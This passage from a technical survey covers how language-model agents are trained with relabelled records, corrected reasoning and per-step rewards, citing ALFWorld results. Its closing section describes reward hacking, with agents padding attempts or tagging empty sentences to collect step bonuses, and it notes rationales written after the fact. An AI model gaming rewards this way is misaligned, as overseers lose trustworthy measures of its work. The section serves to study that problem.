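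When a model imitates only commands, the original agent's intention matters less, because a good route to the fridge is useful whatever the agent intended. Hindsight can still distort what the model learns. Suppose the agent opens drawer 3 while looking for a bowl and finds a CD, which it later puts on a desk. The labeller has a record of where the CD was, so it may mark the visit to drawer 3 as necessary and the visits to other places as irrelevant. The agent had no such information when it opened the drawer, so training on the labelled record treats a lucky guess as a good decision. HSL's prompt reduces the problem by stating that some goals need exploration first. Over many rooms, the model may also learn from such guesses where CDs usually are.

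Relabelling needs more care when the record includes the agent's reasoning. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed attempts at web and tool-use tasks. It first discards attempts with major flaws, such as contradictions or invented observations, and then has two different language models judge whether each remaining attempt fits its new goal. Together, these checks cut the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. On web tasks, training on the relabelled attempts as well as ordinary successes raised the success rate by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points. A similar screen might reject the bowl attempt because of the agent's belief about the fridge. But the 2.9% figure only measures whether the new goals fit the attempts. The remaining reasoning could still be unsound, and thoughts written for the old goal may still refer to that goal.

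### Replacing an action and what follows

*STeCa* keeps the goal and corrects the agent's course. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with an agent that has learned from expert demonstrations and let it attempt the same tasks again. In the bowl example, the expert takes the bowl from cabinet 4 to the sink, cleans it and puts it in a cabinet. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. From the point just after the agent takes the bowl, the agent plays on five times. Suppose it succeeds four times.
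2. From the point just after it goes to the drawer, it plays on another five times and succeeds three times.
3. The success rate has dropped, so STeCa marks "go to drawer 1" as a deviation.
4. GPT-4o receives the history, the bad action and the expert's action. It writes a thought that recognises the mistake and leads to the expert's action, such as "I already have the bowl and should take it to the sink."
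5. The new record contains the agent's steps up to and including the mistake, the new thought, and the rest of the expert's solution. The agent trains on the part after the mistake.

Unlike deleting the detour, this teaches the agent to recover from it. The training data also includes the agent's own successes and expert endings to tasks it failed. The table shows ALFWorld results for a 7-billion-parameter model. IPR also uses step rewards, but it trains the agent to prefer better continuations over worse ones.

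| Training | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| Expert demonstrations and own successes | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| IPR | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| STeCa | 74.3% | 76.1% |
| STeCa, GPT-4o scores each step | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| STeCa, agent writes its own reflections | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| STeCa, ordinary imitation | 72.1% | 74.9% |

STeCa clearly improves on imitating the expert, but it beats IPR by only two games in unfamiliar rooms. How it finds bad steps makes little difference, since asking GPT-4o for scores works almost as well as continuing the game. GPT-4o's reflections seem to matter more. When the agent wrote its own reflections, success fell in both environments that Wang and colleagues tested, ALFWorld and the household simulator VirtualHome.

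The last row compares ordinary imitation with a version that weights each record by its distance from the expert's solution. In ALFWorld, this distance changes each weight by at most 1%, so the small difference in success is probably due to chance.

Five runs per step give a noisy comparison. If the agent has a 60% chance of success both before and after a harmless step, the second estimate will be lower than the first 37% of the time, and STeCa will mark the step as a mistake. GPT-4o then has to explain an error that didn't happen. The expert provides the right action, but GPT-4o's explanation can be false even if the action is good.

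Joining two records can also produce a command that the game would reject. If the agent had walked to the drawer without the bowl, the expert's next command, "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4", would fail because the agent would no longer be at cabinet 4. Similarly, in a run printed in the paper, the agent stands at cabinet 3, remembers a pan in cabinet 2, and takes it without walking back. The transcript shows success, although ALFWorld requires the agent to be at the cabinet. Cabinet 3 also contains different objects in different agents' runs of the same task, so the example is poor evidence of what the agent can do.

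Wang and colleagues tested recovery from mistakes by starting agents immediately after a deviation in 100 ALFWorld cases from unfamiliar rooms. The STeCa agent completed 80%, compared with 71% for IPR and 69% for imitation of the expert. In familiar rooms, the figures were 86%, 75% and 62%, but those cases came from the calibration data, which STeCa also used for training. The tests show that STeCa recovers better, which a higher overall success rate alone would not show. But Wang and colleagues didn't train a version on the same corrections without the reflective sentences, so the tests don't show that those sentences caused the recovery.

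### Reasons written after the action

GPT-4o also wrote the thoughts in STeCa's expert demonstrations. The original records contained only actions, so Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add plausible reasoning before each one. Yang, Li and colleagues had earlier based exploration on this kind of after-the-fact explanation in A3T, the method they described in *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024).

An A3T agent normally writes a reason and then acts, as in ReAct. During exploration, the software replaces the agent's choice with a randomly sampled action about half the time. A second language model called ActRe, which the paper says "inverts the causality of ReAct", then explains the random action. The software puts that explanation before the action in the record, so the agent appears to have reasoned first.

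Suppose the random action is "go to drawer 1" while the agent is already holding the bowl. ActRe might generate the explanation that there could be a cloth in the drawer. If the agent then goes to the sink, cleans the bowl and puts it in a cabinet, A3T keeps the whole record, including the sentence about the cloth. Nobody has checked whether that sentence is sensible, and it did not cause the action, which was chosen at random. The record meets the definition of a flawed success even if every sentence in it is true.

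A3T made 40 exploratory attempts at each training task the agent had failed, enough for even rare lucky runs to turn up. After the first round of exploration, it had collected a success for 99% of the 600 training tasks. A3T discarded the failed exploratory attempts, so the model didn't learn from cases where equally fluent explanations accompanied useless moves. The model did train against failures the agent produced without random actions.

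The trained 7-billion-parameter agent's success in unfamiliar rooms rose from 86% to 94% after one round and 96% after two, then fell to 95%. Yang and colleagues also report 100%, but this counts a game as solved if any of the four successive agents solved it. They quote the same 96% for an older model, LM-BUTLER, which learned from expert commands and wrote no reasoning, so written reasoning is not necessary to reach that success rate. However, LM-BUTLER used demonstrations from all 3,553 training games, far more tasks than A3T needed.

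A3T assumes that the explaining model can find a good reason for any action, including a bad one. The better the model is at this, the more misleading the data becomes, because pointless moves are harder to recognise. A reason invented after the fact could still become a useful guide, because the trained agent writes its reason before acting. Yang and colleagues did not test this by removing or changing the reasons. The practice has continued in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025), which includes a prompt for a model to explain why an agent took its last action on a website.

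### Correcting thoughts during reinforcement learning

GTR rewrites the agent's reasoning during training to prevent thought collapse, in which the agent's thoughts become repetitive and unrelated to what it sees. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed this failure in agents that learned from images by reinforcement learning. In an ALFWorld task to put a keychain in a safe, one agent repeatedly wrote that the image contained no useful information and chose "look". Success fell as the thoughts deteriorated, whereas in the template collapse described in *RAGEN-2* it could hold steady for a while. A larger model and longer training did not prevent thought collapse, but it rarely appeared in card games that took only a few steps.

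GTR adds a corrector, GPT-4o, to PPO training. At each step in ALFWorld:

1. The agent sees an image, writes a thought and chooses an action.
2. The corrector receives the image, the thought, the task, the past actions and the admissible-action list. It checks what is visible, what the next sub-goal should be, and whether the chosen action serves it.
3. If the thought is wrong, the corrector writes a new one.
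4. The agent's own action goes to the game and earns the usual reward. A separate imitation loss trains the agent to write the corrected thought.

At step 5 of the bowl attempt, the corrector would replace the sentence about the fridge with one about taking the bowl to the sink. The agent would still go to the fridge in that attempt, but would be more likely to mention the sink next time.

The main test was Points24, in which the agent sees four playing cards and must build a formula that equals 24. The second test was ALFWorld, with text descriptions removed.

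| Training | Points24 | ALFWorld from images |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 2.5% | 4% |
| Imitating corrected thoughts only | 11.0% | not reported |
| GTR | 17.5% | 17% |

In Points24, the agent did better than its corrector, which solved 13.5% with the help of a program that finds valid formulas, so imitation and rewards each contributed something. The ALFWorld result is less impressive, because the figures for the reinforcement learning methods are their best points during training, and another image model that imitated a scripted expert reached 16%. GTR also ended hopeless attempts early and rewarded correct formatting, so better thoughts may not account for all of its lead over plain reinforcement learning.

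These numbers are not comparable with the much higher success rates of text-based ALFWorld agents, which do not have to recognise objects in pictures. The image agent still had some help from text, since it mentions in one of its thoughts that the safe appears in the list of admissible actions. The corrector sees this list too, so it could write a thought describing an object as visible when only the list shows that it is there.

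In ablations, GTR depended on its corrector. Without the formula-finding program, the corrected thoughts in Points24 were poor and performance did not improve. When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the corrections, the reasoning collapsed again, which suggests that the reward alone could not maintain it. Replacing the corrections with a numerical score from a judge raised the agent's total reward in Points24 but not its success rate.

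Training the agent to copy the corrector's actions as well as its thoughts also worked poorly. The corrector sometimes approved a thought that did not match the action, and the agent learned the mismatch. Copying only thoughts avoids this, but that part of the training does not connect the corrected thought to an action. The agent has to learn the connection through reinforcement learning, which rewards the action it took after its original, uncorrected thought. Wei and colleagues give examples of more coherent reasoning, but they measure only success rates and game rewards.

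### Testing whether the new reasoning affects the action

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a more direct test. A trained model chose between two actions in 400 ALFWorld cases unseen in training. It was right 86.5% of the time when it reasoned first and 80.75% when it had to answer immediately. Reasoning therefore helped, but most correct choices did not need it. When the paper inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the other action, accuracy fell to 50.75%. The original model scored 2.25% in the same test.

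Correcting an agent's reasoning helps only if the reasoning influences its actions, but an agent that always follows its reasoning will also act on its mistakes. The right amount of influence is therefore not obvious. A useful test would give the agent both good and bad reasons and check whether it responds to their content. A3T, STeCa and GTR were not tested in this way.

Another option is to change which part of the record the model learns from. When Liu and colleagues trained on only the reasoning in 30% of examples, inserted reasoning no longer lost influence over the action during training. In a GRPO version, a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 44% to 52% on unfamiliar types of ALFWorld task but only from 82% to 83% on familiar types, so a test on familiar tasks alone would have missed most of the improvement.

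## Rewards for single steps, and tests of whether they find the steps that mattered

STeCa has to find a bad step before it can correct it. Some reinforcement learning methods face this problem in every update, because they score each step separately instead of giving the whole attempt one advantage. Most of them keep GRPO's advantage A and add a score sₜ for step t:

Aₜ = A + λ · sₜ

Here λ sets how much the step score counts. The score can come from a programmed rule, a comparison with other attempts, or a language model's judgement.

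### Rules for tags and for checkable moves

In *RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the agent tags parts of its reasoning with labels such as planning, exploration or reflection. Programmed rules reward actions that help solve the task, and training combines these rewards with a reward for the final outcome. A rule could reward an exploration tag only if the next command takes the agent somewhere new, or a reflection tag only if the agent tries something different after a rejected command.

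In tests on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 83.6% success on the hardest split of unseen tasks. Zhang and colleagues also report far fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors. Rules that discourage repetition would reduce redundant actions almost by definition, so the success rate is better evidence that following the rules helps. None of these results shows that the tagged sentences are true.

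Rules are most reliable when every move has a right answer that a program can compute. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on three such games. In Sudoku, a move earns 1 if the digit matches the puzzle's only solution. In Minesweeper, a move earns 1 if it flags a cell that must hold a mine or reveals a cell that is least likely to hold one, given what is visible so far.

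The Minesweeper rule handles luck particularly well because it gives the best available guess a reward of 1 even if it hits a mine, and gives a reckless guess nothing even if it turns out to be safe. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model solved each game after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 3.9% | 0.8% |
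| Final result only | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| Step scores estimated by playing on from each step | 34.7% | 2.3% |
| Step scores from rules | 56.3% | 10.4% |

Step scores estimated from extra runs did worse than the plain success label in both games, so more frequent feedback can hurt if it is noisy. Yuan and colleagues prove that if a checker misjudges a share ε of moves, it biases the update by at most G · ε, where G is an upper limit on how strongly one move can affect the model.

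They also show why the success label is weak in long games. If an agent must get all T moves right, and gets each one right with probability p, the signal from the label is proportional to T · pᵀ. When p is 90%, the agent wins 35% of ten-move games but only 0.5% of fifty-move games. Mistakes matter less in ALFWorld because the agent can usually repair them.

A similar rule for ALFWorld could reward the agent for searching the unvisited place where bowls most often appeared in the training games. That would score a search by what the agent could have known, but it would also build the benchmark's regular layouts into the reward.

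### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO gets its step scores from the attempts that GRPO has already collected. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, observed that attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, partly because weak agents walk in circles. Their method works like this:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task from the same starting state, and each attempt gets an advantage as in GRPO.
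2. The software finds every state that occurs more than once, within one attempt or across several, and collects the actions the agent took there.
3. Each action gets a discounted return, which is the sum of the later rewards, with more distant ones counting for less. If the only reward is a 1 at the last step T, the return at step t is γ^(T−t), where γ is a number slightly below 1.
4. The step score is the action's return minus the average return of all actions taken from that state. Feng and colleagues test versions with and without a division by the standard deviation.
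5. The method adds this score to the attempt's advantage with equal weight.

Suppose three attempts reach the same state, with the agent at cabinet 4 holding the bowl it has to clean. One goes to the sink and finishes in four commands, one goes to a drawer first and finishes in eight, and one goes to the fridge and fails. With γ = 0.95, the calculation without the division is:

| Next command | Return | Step score |
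|---|---|---|
| go to sinkbasin 1 | 0.86 | +0.34 |
| go to drawer 1 | 0.70 | +0.18 |
| go to fridge 1 | 0 | −0.52 |

The ranking is right, but the pointless visit to the drawer still gets a positive score because one of the other attempts failed. Each step's score also depends on everything that happens afterwards. If the agent had gone to the fridge and later found the right solution by chance, going to the fridge would have scored well too.

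In ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 86.7% when trained with GiGPO and 72.8% with GRPO, averaged over three runs. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 90.8% and 77.6%. GiGPO's extra calculations took about half a second in an update of roughly six minutes. In Chen and Chen's tests, the larger GiGPO agent could still win most games with blank observations, so a higher success rate does not mean that the agent observes more carefully.

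GiGPO needs states that recur. If none do, its step scores are all zero and it becomes GRPO. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the states in a group occurred only once, so it had plenty to compare. Late in training, most states had six to eight visits because all eight attempts followed much the same route. If the attempts also take the same action at each state, comparing them gives no information about the alternatives.

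PPO doesn't need matching states, because its second network, called the critic, estimates future reward at any point. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu and colleagues tested whether a critic can tell good actions from bad ones. They sampled several actions from the same point, played on from each several times, and checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the results did. In both ALFWorld and WebShop, the critic's accuracy fell towards chance for the steps furthest from the end.

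The proposed remedy, SCALE, also trains the critic to predict the probability of eventual success. A step gets credit when this probability rises, and SCALE reduces the credit when the predictions are unreliable. To measure reliability, it compares the critic's squared error with that of a constant forecast. If half of all attempts succeed, a constant forecast of 50% has an error of 0.25. A critic with an error of 0.15 is 40% lower, so it gets a reliability factor of 0.4. SCALE multiplies this by a second factor, the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic explains.

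SCALE improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over baseline methods. But a critic can get a good reliability factor just by identifying easy tasks, even if it can't identify the better action at a given step.

### A judge that sorts steps into roles

*TRIAGE* (2026) uses a language model to classify each step as decisive, exploratory, idle or regressive. The model is given up to five steps on each side of the one it is classifying, but not whether the attempt succeeded. Each category has a fixed score: 1 for decisive progress, 0.5 for useful exploration, −0.1 for idle steps, which are harmless but achieve nothing, and −0.5 for regressive steps, which either damage the agent's position or repeat something it already knows.

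In ALFWorld, λ is 0.2. The table applies these scores to a group of eight attempts in which four succeed, so GRPO's advantage is +1 or −1.

| Step in the bowl task | Role | Advantage in a success | Advantage in a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the bowl | Decisive | +1.20 | −0.80 |
| Opening a cabinet for the first time | Exploration | +1.10 | −0.90 |
| Walking somewhere to no effect | Idle | +0.98 | −1.02 |
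| Opening the same empty cabinet again | Regression | +0.90 | −1.10 |

*TRIAGE* then subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation, which does not change the order. *TRIAGE* argues that a regression in a successful attempt should not get credit for the success, but with these numbers the regression keeps most of that credit. The roles have more influence when nearly all attempts succeed. If all eight succeed, GRPO's advantage is zero, and before the batch adjustment a regression gets −0.10 and a decisive step gets +0.20.

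The table below gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6% | 70.1% |
| GiGPO | 87.8% | 74.3% |
| *TRIAGE* | 87.5% | 77.2% |
| *TRIAGE* without the regression penalty | 81.4% | 73.1% |
| *TRIAGE* without the exploration bonus | 85.8% | 75.5% |
| One progress score from the same judge, without roles | 84.8% | 72.1% |
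| *TRIAGE* with a judge that answers without reasoning | 76.8% | 65.4% |

Penalising regressions accounts for most of the gain in ALFWorld, where a check of logged attempts found that about 48% of steps were regressions. In completed attempts, agents trained with *TRIAGE* also needed 10.4% fewer turns than those trained with GRPO.

The last row shows how much the results depend on the judge. Two people labelled 135 steps by hand, and the paper scored the judge against their labels by F1, which is 100% only if the judge finds every case of a role and raises no false alarms. Reasoning raised the judge's score from 81.1% to 91.9% for regressions in failed attempts, and from 29.2% to 86.1% for regressions in successful ones. Without reasoning, the judge therefore misses most of the errors that the success label also hides, and training on its verdicts was worse than using no judge. Only three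 of the 18 attempts in this check came from ALFWorld, so the judge's accuracy there is uncertain.

Human labels can show that a step looked like a regression, but not that it changed the result. *TRIAGE* acknowledges that its method is not causal identification.

### Setting a price for each kind of error

In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent diagnoses its own mistakes. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first creates training examples by diagnosing a set of attempts. The agent then reads each of its own finished attempts and its outcome, and lists the errors. Every entry names the type of error and the step, and must quote that step exactly. The software discards entries whose quotes don't match.

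The method, FAULT, then estimates how strongly each type of error is linked to failure. It compares attempts at the same task, so task difficulty cannot explain the difference. For two attempts, of which exactly one succeeded, the model for the probability that it was the first is

exp(β · x₁) / [exp(β · x₁) + exp(β · x₂)]

where x is the number of errors of one type per step, and β is the coefficient that FAULT fits to the data. If the error rates are 0.1 and 0.3 and β is −5, the cleaner attempt has a 73% chance of being the success. The most harmful type of error gets a price of 1, and the others get prices in proportion. Types that are not linked to failure cost nothing.

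Take the eight-step attempt that visits a drawer for no reason at step 3 and cools the bowl instead of cleaning it at step 6. Suppose the prices are 0.4 for a detour and 1 for using the wrong appliance, and the penalty strength is 0.5:

1. Each error occurs once in eight steps, so the weighted error rate is (0.4 + 1)/8 = 0.175.
2. The total penalty is 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.0875.
3. FAULT divides the total in proportion to the prices, so step 3 loses 0.025 and step 6 loses 0.0625.

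FAULT caps the total penalty below the difference between the rewards for success and failure. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so tiny penalties stay tiny in a group where every attempt fails. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, that division let a small prediction reward dominate training.

In ALFWorld, 95% of FAULT's groups gave a usable signal, compared with 41% for GRPO and 72% for GiGPO. To test whether the penalties fell on the right steps, Zhu and colleagues had a separate language model mark the decisive error in each failed attempt, without seeing the penalties. They ranked the steps by penalty and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the marked step. This score is 1 if the marked step always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and random ranking 0.266.

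GiGPO was thus hardly better than chance at finding the marked step, although it raises success rates well. The test favors FAULT somewhat, because both FAULT and the reference come from language models reading the transcript for errors, and they may miss the same ones. A matching quote also proves only that the agent wrote those words at that step, not that they were a mistake.

The estimates of how harmful each error is have a similar weakness. The agent knows the outcome when it makes its diagnosis, so it may look harder for errors in failed attempts, which would make those errors appear more harmful. Some errors may also be symptoms of earlier problems. For example, an agent that has lost track of a bowl will search the same places again.

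A 4-billion-parameter model trained with FAULT succeeded at 91.0% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 73.9% for ordinary GiGPO. Part of that gap came from first teaching the model to diagnose errors, which raised GiGPO to 80.6% and GRPO from 49.3% to 71.6%. FAULT did worse than GiGPO and GRPO with this preparation on questions that required searching for evidence, so its benefits seem to depend on the task.

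### Measuring a step's effect by replaying it

Testing these scores requires a standard to compare them with. The most direct one is executed replay, in which the experimenter restores the game to an earlier step, tries a different action, and lets the agent play on. Haiyue Zhang (2026) did this in ALFWorld on a larger scale than usual in *Credit Without Ground Truth*.

For each step, Zhang compared the agent's original action with four alternatives. If p(a) is the agent's chance of finishing the task after action a, the effect of the original action is

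p(original) − ¼ · [p(a₁) + p(a₂) + p(a₃) + p(a₄)]

Suppose the original action leads to success 60% of the time, and four alternatives lead to success 70%, 60%, 50% and 20% of the time. The alternatives average 50%, so the original action has an effect of +10 points, even though a better one was available. The result depends on which alternatives are compared and on which agent continues after the action, since a more capable agent might succeed after any of the five.

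Zhang also reran the original action instead of using its recorded result. The agent's choices are partly random, so an attempt that failed the first time might succeed if the agent repeated the action.

The study covered four steps from each of 43 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model, or 172 steps in total. At each step, Zhang continued the attempt 16 times from each of the five actions, then repeated this with new random choices. This took 27,520 continuations, or 160 for each step.

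The two replays should agree if 16 continuations per action are enough. Zhang measured their agreement with Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the effects, and Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order. The table shows how both correlations changed as the first replay used more continuations while the second always used 16.

| Continuations per action | Pearson | Spearman |
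|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

More continuations made the effect sizes agree much better but hardly improved agreement on how the steps ranked. A likely reason is that a few steps make a large difference and most make little. Both replays would then identify those few steps, which is enough for a high Pearson correlation, but the order of the rest would be mostly noise. For an action that succeeds half the time, the success rate estimated from 16 continuations has a standard error of 12.5 points, which would hide most small effects. Only 3 of the 172 effects in the second replay were clearly different from zero.

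The ranking was more consistent within single attempts. Of the 258 pairs of steps from the same attempt, 108 were tied in at least one replay. The two replays agreed on the order of 103 of the other 150, or 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The overall Spearman correlation was 0.330, with an interval from 0.134 to 0.517, so the true agreement could be noticeably higher or lower. A developer who treats the ranking from one replay like this as correct would be relying on an order that a second replay often reverses.

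STeCa compares neighbouring steps instead of alternative actions, so Zhang's figures don't apply to it directly. But it uses only five continuations per step, so its estimates must be even noisier.

Zhang compared two kinds of step score with the effects of actions measured in an earlier set of replays, which used three continuations per action. One kind came from a 72-billion-parameter judge model that rated each step −1, 0 or 1. The other, called implicit credit, depends on the probability a model assigns to the action when given the outcome of the attempt. The judge's scores had a median rank correlation of 0.114 with the measured effects, which was unlikely to be due to chance. The median for implicit credit was 0.019.

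With 16 continuations, the judge's median correlation was 0.775 across 13 of the 43 attempts. The other 30 had no ranking to test, because the judge gave all four steps the same rating or the replay showed no differences. A judge with three ratings may therefore be informative about only a minority of attempts.

### Finding a better action or finding the right step

A developer might use step scores to repair failures by going back to the worst step and trying something else. Zhang tested this on 30 failed attempts, using a score to choose one of four steps. Zhang used the first replay to find the most successful of four alternatives at that step, and the second to measure how often that alternative succeeded.

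Replacing the action at the step selected by implicit credit raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points over rerunning the original action, with an interval of 0.6 to 20.6. Replacing the action at the step where the agent was least confident in its output gave the same gain. The two methods selected the same step in 23 of the 30 cases, so their results are not independent evidence.

This result may not be due to the scores, because they were used only to pick the step, while the first replay was used to pick the alternative action. To test the scores' contribution, Zhang also picked steps at random and used the first replay to find the best alternative there. The steps picked by the scores did 3.33 points better than the random ones, with an interval of −2.1 to 13.3, so the scores may be useful, but the data are also compatible with no benefit. The steps picked by the judge did 3.54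 points better than the random ones, with an interval that starts at zero.

The test is insensitive because a random choice among only four steps will match the score's choice about a quarter of the time. Zhang later let implicit credit choose from all 1,324 eligible steps in the same failures and ran new replays. This test compared versions of the procedure and did not compare scored steps with random ones. Using the first set of results to pick the alternative added only 0.83 points over taking the agent's first-listed alternative, compared with 7.5 points in the four-step test. Telling the scoring model the outcome lowered the success rate by 0.83 points. The intervals for both 0.83-point differences included zero.

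### Why a transcript may not settle the question

Replay takes a lot of compute, so most methods try to estimate a step's effect from finished attempts. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Chenchen Zhang (2026) proves that without further assumptions, the text, the action and the outcome may not be enough to tell even whether the action helped or hurt.

The proof uses two imaginary worlds that produce identical records. In a household version, a hidden coin is flipped before each attempt. The text is always the same, but the agent takes the left door after heads and the right door after tails, perhaps because of a cue missing from the record, and it succeeds every time. The worlds differ only in what would have happened if the agent had taken the other door.

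| Coin | Door taken | Result | Other door in world A | Other door in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Left | Success | Failure | Success |
| Tails | Right | Success | Success | Failure |

In world A, the left door always leads to success, while the right door leads to success only after tails. Taking the left door therefore raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, an effect of +½. In world B, the right door always leads to success and the left door does so only after heads, so the effect of taking the left door is −½. Both worlds produce the same records, so no formula or judge that uses only those records can tell the worlds apart, however many records there are.

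The survey also proves that replay avoids the problem. If the experimenter restores the complete state and plays on in the same way after each action, the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of the effect. Feeding the old text back to the model is not enough if the environment has since changed. A program can restore an ALFWorld game exactly, which is an advantage of household simulators over live websites.

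The two-world problem is less severe in text games than the proof may suggest. An ALFWorld agent chooses its action from its prompt, so if the record contains the entire prompt, no hidden fact about the room can influence the choice. However, two attempts rarely share exactly the same prompt, so there is little to compare.

GiGPO gets more comparisons by matching attempts that reach the same game state, but those attempts can have different histories. Suppose two agents stand at the same cabinet in identical rooms. One has a clear record of where it has searched, goes to the desk and eventually succeeds. The other is stuck in a loop, goes to a drawer and fails. The better history may explain both the choice of the desk and the success, but GiGPO credits the visit to the desk, and running more attempts would not remove this bias.

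### Skill and luck on the way to the same reward

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a small example to show that even standard advantage estimates can miss an important step. An agent acts at random, choosing first between a "skill" branch and a "luck" branch. On the skill branch, one final action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the final action.

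If one attempt on each branch succeeds, both get a reward of 1, and GRPO gives every action in them the same advantage. But the final action on the luck branch should get no credit, because it had no effect. Li and colleagues also argue that choosing the skill branch deserves more credit than choosing the luck branch, because a good final action can affect the outcome only on the skill branch.

An ordinary step-by-step advantage credits the final actions correctly but gives both first choices zero credit, because a random agent wins half the time on either branch. Executed replay with the same random agent would produce the same credits, because it measures what a step is worth to the agent as it currently plays. The choice of branch becomes valuable only once the agent has learned how to finish.

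Li and colleagues instead use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the agent's actions. To calculate an action's share φₜ, the method replaces different sets Z of actions with typical ones and measures how much the result drops, f(Z). It then averages how much further the result drops when the replacements also include action t:

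φₜ = Σ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! · [f(Z with t) − f(Z)]

The sum runs over every set of the other actions. In a simplified version with two actions, where the lucky reward counts at its average of ½, the calculation for the skill attempt is:

1. Replacing only the final action lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.5, a drop of 0.5.
2. Replacing only the first action leaves the agent on the skill branch half the time. The expected reward is then 0.75, a drop of 0.25.
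3. Replacing both gives 0.5, a drop of 0.5.
4. The first action's share is the average of 0.25 (replaced alone) and 0 (replaced after the final action), which is 0.125. The final action's share is the average of 0.5 and 0.25, which is 0.375.

In the luck attempt, none of these replacements changes the expected reward, so both actions get zero. The method therefore separates skill from luck in both places.

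A language agent's attempt is much harder to analyze this way. In a ten-step attempt, there are 1,024 possible sets of steps to replace, and the agent must play on from a changed game for each set. Li and colleagues estimate the Shapley values by sampling, and they prove that rewarding actions by these values does not change which behavior is best. But they tested the method in environments small enough to list every state in a table, so its benefit for language agents is unproven.

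### How a wrong ranking can still improve training

A step score can improve training even if it ranks the steps of an attempt incorrectly. Suppose a developer adds the same number b to the score of every possible action at one step. That step may move to the top of the ranking, but the expected update stays the same:

Σₐ π(a) · b · ∇log π(a) = b · ∇ Σₐ π(a) = 0

Here π(a) is the probability of action a. The probabilities always add up to 1, so b cannot favor one action over another. Training depends on comparing different actions at the same step, not on the order of different steps, as Haiyue Zhang also points out. A poor rank correlation therefore does not by itself show that a score is useless for training.

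The argument applies only to errors that affect every action at a step equally. A judge that scores a useful search as pointless changes the comparison between actions, and so does a critic that can't correctly rank two actions. The critic in *From Outcomes to Steps* failed at this ranking for early steps. *TRIAGE*'s results with a weak judge show that training with wrong scores can be worse than training with no scores.

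A higher success rate also doesn't prove that a score found the right steps. FAULT and *TRIAGE* let the model learn from groups in which every attempt has the same outcome, and they discourage repetition, which helps in ALFWorld whichever step was decisive. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, even a coin-flip reward, which carries no information about which step mattered, improved agents.

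A better test would change only the information in the score. Zhang tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One copy trained with scores from a model that knew how each attempt had ended, and the other with scores from a model that did not. On 128 tasks, both copies started with 77 successes. After six updates they had 70 and 72. The test was too short to show much, because only 7 of the 96 groups used to train the first copy contained both successes and failures.

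### When agents learn to satisfy the scoring rules

An agent trained on step scores can learn to raise its scores without making better decisions. If a rule rewards visiting new places, an agent holding the clean bowl could tour the remaining cabinets before putting it away. ALFWorld's success label would still be 1 if the agent finished within 50 steps. If a rule for rewarding reflection checks only the next command, an agent could also attach a reflection tag to a meaningless sentence.

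*RLVMR* reports a drop in redundant actions, which suggests that its agents did not pad their attempts in this way. The drop does not show whether their tagged reasoning became more honest or just better formatted.

The design of the reward can limit the damage. *TRIAGE* adds each score only to the step that earned it, so an early step gains nothing from setting up bonuses later. FAULT's cap prevents an agent from making up for a failure by avoiding recorded errors. Zhu and colleagues also don't train the agent's diagnoses on the reward, because the agent could otherwise lower its penalties by reporting fewer errors. But training the actions still changes the model that produces the diagnoses, and the agent may learn to make mistakes that its diagnoses tend to miss.

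Programs that compute the right move are harder to exploit, but few household tasks have such a program. Yuan and colleagues warn that learned step rewards are vulnerable to exploitation. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* criticises methods that reward steps for looking like reflection or verification without estimating whether they contribute to success. Its method, CVT-RL, estimates a step's contribution by changing it, for example by deleting it, and rejects invalid changes. The measured rate of reward hacking was 3.9% with CVT-RL and 7.2% with a baseline that had the same information. An independent human audit found rates of 4.6% and 8.1%. Under attacks designed to evade the detector, CVT-RL's rate rose to 7.1%.
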